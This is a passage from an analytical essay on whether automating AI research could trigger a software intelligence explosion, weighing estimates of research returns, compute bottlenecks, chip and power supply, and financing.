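| Chess programs | 0.8 |
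| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how much data it needs) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Image recognition is probably the most relevant of these to modern AI, and its estimate has a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4.

Forethought then adjusts for two things such estimates leave out. The estimates measure training efficiency, so they miss improvements that developers make to a finished model, such as better prompts and tools, and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency. Correcting for each omission might raise the estimate of *r* by up to a factor of two, which leads to a best guess of roughly 1 to 4. Holding hardware constant lowers this to between 0.5 and 2, since past software progress may have depended on ever more compute for experiments.

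These adjustments are guesses, and they are as large as the differences they are meant to settle. The final range extends proportionally as far below 1 as above it, so it gives little reason to expect one outcome over the other. Forethought's conclusion that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" is about as much as this evidence can support.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published newer estimates of *r* in 2025, and Chan and colleagues build on them. Ho and Whitfill used publication records to measure the growth of research effort and compared it with estimates of how fast training efficiency had improved. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent interval is entirely above 1 only for language models, at 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two subfields are 0.73 to 2.09 and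 0.38 to 2.71.

The intervals don't cover all of the uncertainty, because the data have flaws that a statistical model cannot correct. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which pass information past a network's layers and came largely from computer vision research. A count of language researchers leaves out that effort. If the number of missing researchers grew more slowly than the number counted, the true *r* is higher than the estimate, and if it grew faster, the true *r* is lower. On the output side, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each subfield, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

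Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort with data from one company, OpenAI. Between 2022 and 2025, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, which gives an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. This method ignores research outside the company, so it too could be off in either direction, but the result shows how easily a reasonable change of measure can move the estimate across the threshold. They add that if labour grows while experimental compute stays fixed, every estimate falls to about a third of its value under a standard assumption about how the two combine, which puts all of them below 1.

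### What an r above 1 would mean for speed

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if *r* stayed at the published values and no other bottleneck appeared. Averaging the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by about 31 percent, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, this takes around 17 months. At that speed, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

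This result depends on more than *r*, because how strongly progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means twice as many researchers working at once make 2.6 times as much progress, whereas duplicated effort should push λ below 1. If both exponents were half as large, *r* would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 2.7 years.

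The calculation could also be too conservative, because it starts from today's pace. Full automation might enormously enlarge the research workforce before any feedback begins, and Forethought roughly guesses that efficiency would then double every month or two. If the first doubling took one month and the exponents were the same as before, a further tenfold speed-up would take about four months. So to tell whether an explosion would be rapid, researchers would need to know λ and the starting pace as well as *r*.

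### Why r could fall

A physical limit presumably caps what AI software can achieve on a given stock of chips. At that limit, *r* must be 0 because more research brings no further progress. The important question is how quickly *r* falls as software approaches that limit.

Suppose that in the accelerating case from the table, β starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.05 with each doubling of efficiency, while λ stays at 0.6. After four doublings the two are equal and progress stops accelerating, with the software only 16 times more efficient. If β rises by 0.01 per doubling instead, acceleration lasts for twenty doublings, or a millionfold improvement, but the growth rate only rises to about four times its starting value. An *r* that begins above 1 and falls slowly can therefore produce enormous progress without a very large change in pace.

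Forethought thinks the limits are probably far away. Humans are presumably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible. The first AI systems able to automate AI research will also probably use orders of magnitude more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. And the sooner full automation arrives, the fewer easy gains people will have used up.

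Past estimates could also be too high for a period of fixed hardware. Some algorithms work well only at large scale. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains with a lot of training compute than with little. Each increase in computing power may therefore have made new, easy discoveries possible, which researchers would not get if their hardware stayed the same.

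Another problem is that the estimates of *r* use the efficiency of training, while the size of the AI workforce in the equation depends directly on how efficiently finished models run. Chan and colleagues can connect the two only by assuming that more capable AI counts as proportionally more researchers, which they call "potentially questionable". If gains in capability are worth more than that, *r* is higher than estimated.

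Some discoveries could also be easier for AI than for people. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster whom Smith quotes, argues that AI research resembles the kinds of mathematics where AI has recently done well. In those areas, AI found many easy results that people had missed by being persistent and connecting ideas from many neighbouring fields. This seems plausible for AI research, where a computer can check many results. But the supply of overlooked ideas will run out, so it may do more to speed up progress at the start than to keep *r* high later.

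### Naam's sceptical case

The writer and technology forecaster Ramez Naam thinks current returns are much too low for an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very fast compared with other technologies, but he doesn't expect an explosion any time soon. He also says he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

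*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) restates some evidence from OpenAI. The company's use of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, rose 124-fold per researcher, but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Its models also needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding benchmark results had suggested. More generally, Naam argues that training and thinking time both have steeply diminishing returns, so keeping up the pace of progress takes ever more resources. Anthropic reports that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace.

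A curve through the token and experiment figures implies that each doubling of token use brought only about 7 percent more experiments. These figures are a poor basis for estimating *r*, which relates research effort to improvements in efficiency, because they measure neither. Tokens are a poor measure of effort because a model can spend many of them on a small task. The number of experiments is a poor measure of progress because a well-chosen experiment counts the same as a useless one. And if the company's chips were already busy, the number of experiments could hardly have risen, however good the ideas were. The figures may therefore reflect a shortage of compute more than a shortage of ideas.

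A similar problem affects the argument that steady progress takes exponentially more resources. If a benchmark score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, a graph of the score against compute flattens out, but the same data form a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale. Acceleration depends on how much each extra point adds to research, which neither graph shows.

An older sceptical argument from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, shows how much the choice of scale matters. Chess programs need huge amounts of extra computation for modest gains in playing strength. If designing machines is similar, a machine's intelligence might grow at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence. Over a time T, its intelligence would then grow roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line.

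Suppose a chess program gains 100 rating points in one year, 105 in the next and 110 in the year after, and that every 100 points are worth a doubling of computing power. Its rating then rises in almost a straight line. But the computing power its original version would need to play equally well grows by a factor of 2.00, then 2.07, then 2.14, which is faster than exponential growth. Both descriptions are correct, so a flattening curve can't rule out an intelligence explosion, and an exponential rise in efficiency can't establish that one is coming.

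Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak is better evidence because it uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the strength of the loop through AI is the product of two elasticities. As long as both elasticities use the same scale of capability, stretching or squeezing that scale raises one and lowers the other by the same factor, so the product doesn't change.

But this estimate describes today's loop, in which people still do much of the work. Suppose again that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so *r* is 1.5. While people do most of the research, 1 percent better AI might add only 0.1 percent to effective research labour. The loop through AI then has a strength of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, but it needs 0.4 to offset the growing difficulty. It is almost seven times too weak, which is within Naam's range. After full automation, 1 percent better AI adds 1 percent to research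 labour. The loop's strength rises to 0.6, which is more than 0.4, so progress accelerates.

So Naam can be right about the present without being right about what happens after full automation. He also points out that AI doing all of the research would still face diminishing returns. That is true, but whether they are steep enough to prevent acceleration depends on *r*, and estimates of *r* are uncertain. If progress had not visibly accelerated so far, that would be only weak evidence for his view, because research is not yet fully automated. Whether it has accelerated is also disputed. Smith cites a November 2026 report in which the evaluation organisation METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up in late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration.

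A direct test would compare research effort with efficiency inside a company whose experimental compute stays about the same. Effort would have to include the work of AI systems, weighted by how much they contribute. If doubling cumulative effort consistently brought less than a doubling of efficiency, diminishing returns would be strong enough to stop the acceleration.

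## Can software keep improving without more computing power?

Reasoning alone rarely shows whether a new algorithm will work, so researchers usually have to test it. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no extra chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments. For a while they could learn more from each experiment. But once they had perfected their experiments, the number they could run would limit progress, and each new discovery would take more experiments than the last.

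Tom Davidson considers compute bottlenecks the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. But in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he finds a good chance that compute won't slow an explosion until its late stages. Writing the objection as a formula helps show why people disagree about it.

### How much can extra labour achieve?

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with this production function:

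Y = [a·C^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress at a given level of difficulty, *C* is experimental compute and *L* is research labour, whether human or AI. All three are scaled to equal 1 today. The formula raises each input to the power ρ (rho), takes a weighted average and raises the result to the power 1/ρ. The weight *a* reflects how much compute matters at today's mix of inputs. If *a* is 0.5, adding 1 percent to either input speeds up progress by about 0.5 percent.

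The number ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes, and if it is negative, they are complements.

If compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit, and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the formula reduces to a^(1/ρ). With *a* = 0.5 and ρ = −1, this equals 2, so even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could at most double the pace of progress. With ρ = −0.2, the limit is a 32-fold increase.

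| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No cap |

Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a value of about −0.4 from US manufacturing, which would limit progress to about six times today's pace. Estimates for the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15.

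These estimates are a weak guide to AI research. As Forethought notes, the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold in the underlying data, while automation could multiply research labour by many thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. Both points are reasons to distrust the caps in the table, but the first doesn't show that the true cap is higher.

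### Progress can slow down even without a cap

Ryan Greenblatt prefers a formula that has no cap. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which discusses the effect of an Anthropic model on the company's own research, he assumes that the pace of AI R&D is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Economists call this form Cobb–Douglas, and the production function above approaches it as ρ approaches 0. With ten times the labour and the same compute, progress is about 3.5 times faster, and each further tenfold increase in labour multiplies the pace by about 3.5 again. "Labour" here means how fast the employees work, which Greenblatt thinks is worth more than extra employees.

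He intends the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold, so progress could still hit a limit with larger changes. He is also unsure of the exponents. He finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, and with these a tenfold increase in labour would speed up progress by a factor of 2 or 5, respectively. METR (2026) similarly guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for overall R&D to go twice as fast.

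Even without a cap, progress may not accelerate. If only labour grows, doubling it raises total research effort by just 46 percent in Greenblatt's formula. Progress then accelerates only if 0.55 × *r* is above 1, which means *r* must be more than 1.8. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, based on publication data, were between 1.2 and 1.9.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the general conditions for explosive growth using the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ).

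| σ | How labour and compute combine | What explosive growth requires |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Substitutes | *r* above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Cobb–Douglas | *r* × labour's exponent above 1 |
| Below 1 | Complements | Ideas that get easier to find as software improves |

The condition for complements is implausible, because if it held, a fixed number of human researchers could also produce an explosion. But these are conditions for growth that accelerates forever. If labour and compute are only mild complements and *r* is high enough, progress could still accelerate for a while before the cap takes effect.

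### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from the choices of AI companies. Their 27 observations cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024.

They assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research they want to do. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers. If the two are good substitutes, companies should buy so much more compute that its share of their spending grows. If they are complements, companies still need both, so compute's share should shrink as its price falls. σ is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute.

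Measured this way, σ is 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes and a fixed supply of compute would not cap progress. But when Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, the inputs are perfect complements, and extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

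The results are opposite because the two prices moved in opposite directions. A unit of compute became much cheaper, and the companies bought more of it. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages, and the companies kept paying for these experiments, as one would expect if they had no substitute.

We can't determine from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time, only a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, which suggests a very different ratio.

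A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time would. The problem is worse for frontier-sized experiments, since a fixed ratio means that their number never changes. The equation that Whitfill and Wu fit to the data explains 98 percent of the variation, but part of that fit is automatic because the fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides.

The two versions still give very different estimates in most of their checks. With DeepMind alone, for which they have the best wage data, the estimates are 2.30 and −0.01. But when they adjusted the price of compute, the raw-compute estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just below 1 and so on the complements side. Better algorithms would justify an adjustment in this direction, because they let each chip do more useful work. Compute has therefore become cheaper even faster than rental prices suggest,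 which makes the companies' response to the price look weaker. At 0.89, the cap would still be more than 300 times today's pace if *a* is 0.5. So even the more optimistic version is compatible with either answer, though not with a low cap.

### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

Suppose a company has 1,000 units of research compute, and its largest training run also takes 1,000 units. If a useful experiment needs a hundredth as much compute as that run, it takes 10 units, and the company can run 100 of them. Better algorithms then make training twice as efficient. The company can repeat its old experiments for 5 units each, so it can run 200. But it will also use the better algorithms to train a more capable model with the same 1,000 units. If a useful experiment still needs a hundredth as much compute as the largest run, it still takes 10 units, and the company can still run only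 100.

If the old experiments remain informative, better software increases both inputs to research, because the same chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. As long as both grow equally fast, progress accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, even if labour and experiments are strong complements. If experiments must instead keep up with the frontier, their number stays fixed and the cap applies.

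Davidson thinks that researchers could learn from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of the company's compute. This depends on small experiments predicting results in large models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The opposite also happens. Training a model to reason before it answers would probably have been wasted effort with GPT-2, but it became very important for models of GPT-4's size and above. AI researchers might get better at predicting such differences, though they would probably need data from large runs to learn how.

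They could also choose better experiments, stop failing ones early and make all the surrounding code more efficient. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be at a company if everyone were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times faster. This suggests that researcher quality matters a lot, but the evidence is only eight people's guesses about a hypothetical company. The gain from avoiding bad experiments is also limited. If half of all experiments are useless, perfect selection only doubles the number of useful ones, and any further gain has to come from better ideas.

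History seems to support the view that frontier-sized experiments aren't essential. Forethought notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is probably the best of the counterarguments. However, the number of researchers grew over the same period, which could have made up for the drop in experiments, and some of the measured progress may have come from larger training runs rather than new discoveries.

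Davidson also argues that, given time, firms invent methods that make better use of abundant inputs such as labour, which is why long-run estimates of ρ are closer to 0. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, and they need only one route to better AI that doesn't depend on large experiments. But they would still have to find out which new methods work, and many alternatives, such as generating training data, also use compute.

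His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up progress less than tenfold, or even less than thirtyfold. Nobody has observed such a situation, so this is a judgement. He also says that the exact value in this range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That seems to understate the difference, since with a thousand times the labour, progress at −0.2 is a third as fast as at 0.

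Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. That is a demanding definition of an explosion, and a smaller explosion would be more likely.

### Compute has grown much faster than labour

The history of AI since 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and started the current boom, is another argument against a low cap. Greenblatt and Lifland note in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* that the compute available for AI research has since grown by more than seven orders of magnitude. The number of researchers has grown far less. If compute and researchers were strong complements, one of them should have been nearly useless for much of this time.

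Suppose that since 2012 compute has grown ten-million-fold and labour a thousandfold, and that both inputs matter equally today. With ρ = −0.4, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by less than 2 percent. This is hard to believe, because a few people's ideas made such a difference to the field. With ρ = −0.2, the figure is about 9 percent, which is less implausible. A low value of ρ also implies that companies should spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, but that share has not shrunk.

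But the argument works only if raw compute is the right input. Training runs grew along with the stock of chips, so the number of frontier-sized experiments did not grow ten-million-fold and probably fell. If research depends on experiments of that size, companies had to spend more and more on compute just to keep up, and strong complementarity fits the history quite well.

Greenblatt and Lifland also offer a thought experiment with three companies that have the same total compute. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company and has a year to do its research. SlowCorp has only a week, a fifth of the staff, and nobody better than NormalCorp's median researcher. AutomatedCorp has 50 years, 50 times the staff, and only world-class researchers. (It stands for a company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people, so all three companies' chips do the same amount of work.)

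Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If losing that much labour slows progress so sharply, gaining even more should speed it up by about as much, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp. His best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects a much smaller speed-up has to explain why extra labour stops being useful at roughly the level today's companies happen to have.

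One possible explanation is that labour and compute are complements, like the bakery's cooks and ovens. In the production function with ρ = −1, a tenfold cut in labour makes progress 5.5 times slower, but a tenfold increase makes it only 1.8 times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because the ratio of compute to labour has already varied widely. Their reply therefore has the same weakness as the historical argument.

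*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) takes the opposite extreme and treats experimental compute as the only source of algorithmic progress. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. The model leaves no role for extra AI researchers, so we can't use it to estimate how much they would help. But past data don't clearly contradict the model, because compute and labour grew together.

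### Improvements that pay off only in large models

A fixed stock of chips limits training runs as well as experiments. This matters if new algorithms bring their full benefit only in larger models.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, changed or removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most components made training less than twice as efficient. Together, all the changes they tested made it only 7.9 times as efficient, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer.

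They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the much larger training runs of 2023, they estimated that switching to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and training data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and all the other changes they counted contributed only 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a reduction of about 3,400 times.

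So much of what looked like a stream of discoveries may have been the growing benefit of two of them as companies trained ever larger models. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which models are compared. As transformers with the same modern design get larger each year, their efficiency advantage over LSTMs of the same scale grows by about 63 percent a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers doesn't grow.

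Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with an equation in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability until *A* reaches *T*. After that, improving them further does not raise capability unless the company also increases training compute, however brilliant its AI researchers are.

The effect on *r* could be large. Drawing on Gundlach and colleagues' work, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress in the initial training of language models is 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so replacing the frontier rate with the small-scale rate multiplies *r* by ln 1.5 / ln 2.5, or about 0.44. An *r* of 1.4 would fall to about 0.6, well below the threshold for acceleration.

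This is only a rough guide to what would happen if training compute stopped growing. A company that stopped adding chips could still do enormous training runs, and could keep discovering algorithms that work well at that size. Many of the algorithms found so far favour large models, perhaps because researchers expected compute to keep growing. Academic researchers with small budgets already look for other kinds to some extent, and companies with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to do the same, though nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

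The measurements themselves are also uncertain. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the extrapolation covers roughly five orders of magnitude of compute, so a small error in the slope makes a big difference. The experiments also left out better training data and methods for teaching models to reason. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain more easily than larger models. On the other hand, extra training compute is one possible cause of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

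Anson Ho's Epoch AI article weighs this evidence against another correction in the opposite direction. Software efficiency may be improving about tenfold a year, not threefold as many estimates of *r* assume, which would raise *r* considerably. Even so, Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than he had believed, and gives about a 15 percent chance to 100,000-fold software progress within a year. That is within Davidson's range for almost the same event, so the two disagree less than their arguments suggest.

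### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data, and that new experiments would be more useful. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. If those with small budgets did almost as well, compute would be a weak constraint. They also suggest training new algorithms at a range of sizes to see how often results from small runs hold in large ones, and varying algorithms and training data separately to find out how much each contributes to progress.

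The main obstacle is cost, because testing whether an idea works at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which very few organisations can afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI systems instead of human researchers in the experiments that assign budgets at random. An even cheaper option is for companies to ask their managers how much more progress the company would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

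METR (2026) measured returns to research spending using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 percent improvement. AI agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress soon levelled off, and people became the better investment at a budget somewhere between zero and $3,000. The agents' costs include both their own thinking and their experiments, so the result doesn't show which of the two ran short, and the agents may simply have run out of good ideas.

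Companies with little compute provide a natural experiment. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If companies with so little compute kept discovering important algorithms, that would be evidence that compute does not tightly constrain software progress. Keeping up with the leaders would be weaker evidence, because companies can do so by copying published ideas and training on the outputs of stronger models.

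An experiment would also have to change the amount of labour a great deal to distinguish a low cap from no cap. If labour and compute matter equally today, doubling labour speeds up progress by 41 percent with ρ = 0 and by 40 percent with ρ = −0.2, a difference no realistic study could detect. With a hundred times the labour, progress is 10 times faster with ρ = 0 and 6 times faster with ρ = −0.2. A company can't hire a hundred times as many people for a test, but it could run a hundred times as many AI researchers on a small project while keeping the compute for experiments fixed.

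## How fast can chips, electricity and investment grow?

A software intelligence explosion by definition involves no new chips, but in practice AI companies keep buying them. More hardware would ease a shortage of experimental compute, and it could keep progress going after software gains run out. How much it helps depends on how fast the hardware supply can grow and whether AI can speed up that growth.

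The stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year on average since 2022, but growth slowed to 2.6-fold in a recent year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The stock can't keep growing faster than these sales do. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

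The number of AI researchers that chips can run has grown faster than raw computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

A single company's compute can also grow faster than the world total. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI, so the leading developers could expand by outbidding other users. But a company with a tenth of the world's AI chips can grow at most tenfold this way, after which further growth depends on new production.

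### Better chips

New chips do more work for each unit of electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power per watt of leading systems rose 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because chips became more efficient. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten months. Together, these figures imply a similar rise in computing power per watt, of about 1.4-fold a year.

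AI could do much of the chip design, but it would get feedback more slowly than in software research because many hardware experiments must be done physically. Chip factories then need months to adopt a new technology and many more to produce enough of the new chips to matter.

This last delay gets shorter if the new chip is much better. If the stock grew 2.6-fold in a year, about 60 percent of today's AI computing power comes from chips less than a year old. Suppose the factories switched to a chip twice as powerful and kept making chips at the past year's rate. The new chips would match the computing power of the entire existing stock after about ten months, or after about two months if they were ten times as powerful. So the chip technology loop could speed up considerably without any new factories, as long as large improvements in design remain possible. Forethought guesses that chips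 could become about a hundred times better within the current paradigm, and that going much further would require approaching a physical limit on the energy efficiency of computation.

### More factories

A new chip factory takes years to build and equip. AI could fairly quickly help existing factories waste fewer chips and keep their machines running. Replacing the people who build factories, install the equipment and mine the materials would take capable robots. Forethought expects AI to automate this work last, partly because robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

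The long lead time also means that someone has to pay for a factory before knowing how much demand there will be for its chips. AI companies already face this problem with servers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how buying too much capacity erodes a company's profit margins, while buying too little leaves it unable to serve its customers. In April 2026, Anthropic had bought too little, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. The problem is probably worse for factories, because their owners have to plan further ahead. If an intelligence explosion took the industry by surprise, the factories available at the start would have been sized for much slower growth in demand.

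### Data centres and electricity

The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Constructing the buildings faster might not, by itself, shorten this by much. At a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, China, satellite images showed one building structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, but the building didn't begin operating until May 2026. For another building there, Epoch AI allows three months just to install the servers.

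AI data centres now draw tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the electricity use of New York State. Better chips reduce the electricity needed for each calculation, but not fast enough to stop total demand from growing. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and computing power per watt grows 1.4-fold, electricity use must grow about 1.8-fold a year. Starting from 30 gigawatts, it would reach about 170 after three years. For comparison, The Information cites a McKinsey projection that data-centre demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030.

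In the United States, connecting new power plants to the grid is a serious obstacle. The Daily Star reports that at the end of 2024, the projects waiting for a connection had nearly twice the capacity of all the country's existing power plants. This probably overstates how much power is on the way, since developers don't build everything they propose, but a queue this large suggests that connections are scarce.

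AI might shorten the wait for a grid connection by doing the engineering studies faster or finding spare capacity on existing lines. It would help less with building transmission lines, and not at all when a local authority refuses a permit. Companies can also avoid the queue by generating electricity on site, which usually costs more.

AI developers would probably accept a much higher price for electricity, because chips are by far their largest expense. Anthropic's suppliers have raised $34.5 billion of debt for a little over one gigawatt of computing systems, and about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. That is roughly three times as much debt per gigawatt for the computing systems as for the buildings. Leaving those systems idle for a year would waste far more money than expensive electricity would cost. So the time it takes to get power is likely to constrain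 developers more than its price.

### Who pays?

Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year. In the United States, investment in computing infrastructure rose from 0.7 percent of GDP to 1.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep building.

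The Information describes capital as the primary bottleneck in the AI build-out. It cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and it puts the total investment required by 2030 at close to $7 trillion.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that capital is not the tightest constraint in the near term, based on the debt that Anthropic's suppliers raised. When Anthropic announced its $50 billion investment plan in November 2025, its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Investors still agreed to finance the computing systems. The chip company Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and most of that $30 billion pays 5.75 percent interest. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5 percent. If capital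 were the tightest constraint, lenders would probably have refused the unprotected loan or demanded a much higher rate.

This is good evidence about one fast-growing company in a favourable market, but weaker evidence about a downturn. Broadcom and Google, which supports the data-centre loans, can absorb losses if one customer fails. But both profit from selling AI hardware, so if demand fell across the industry, their income would fall just as lenders called on their guarantees.

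Capital also becomes a harder limit as the sums grow. If spending doubled every year from $1 trillion, it would reach $32 trillion in five years, about as much as the US economy now produces in a year. Growth like this can't last unless AI makes the economy much larger. It could continue for a few years if AI companies' revenue keeps rising quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026.

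### China has the power but not the chips

The scarcest of these inputs varies by country. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world. Horinger has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing power.

Electricity is unlikely to be holding China back in AI. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a vast expansion of China's power supply, and Bank of America analysts estimate that industrial electricity costs 30 percent less there on average than in the United States.

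China's main shortage is chips. US export controls restrict its access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and Huawei's chips are less powerful and less energy-efficient than Nvidia's. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home.

Epoch AI expects computing power at the Horinger data centre to grow more slowly than electrical capacity. Its *Huawei Horinger* estimates that in August 2026 the site had computing power equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and an electrical capacity of 170 megawatts. By early 2028, Epoch AI projects that the site's electrical capacity will slightly more than double, while its computing power will grow by only about three-quarters. If the record for the world's largest data centre keeps doubling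 every seven months, that record will grow about sixfold over the same period.

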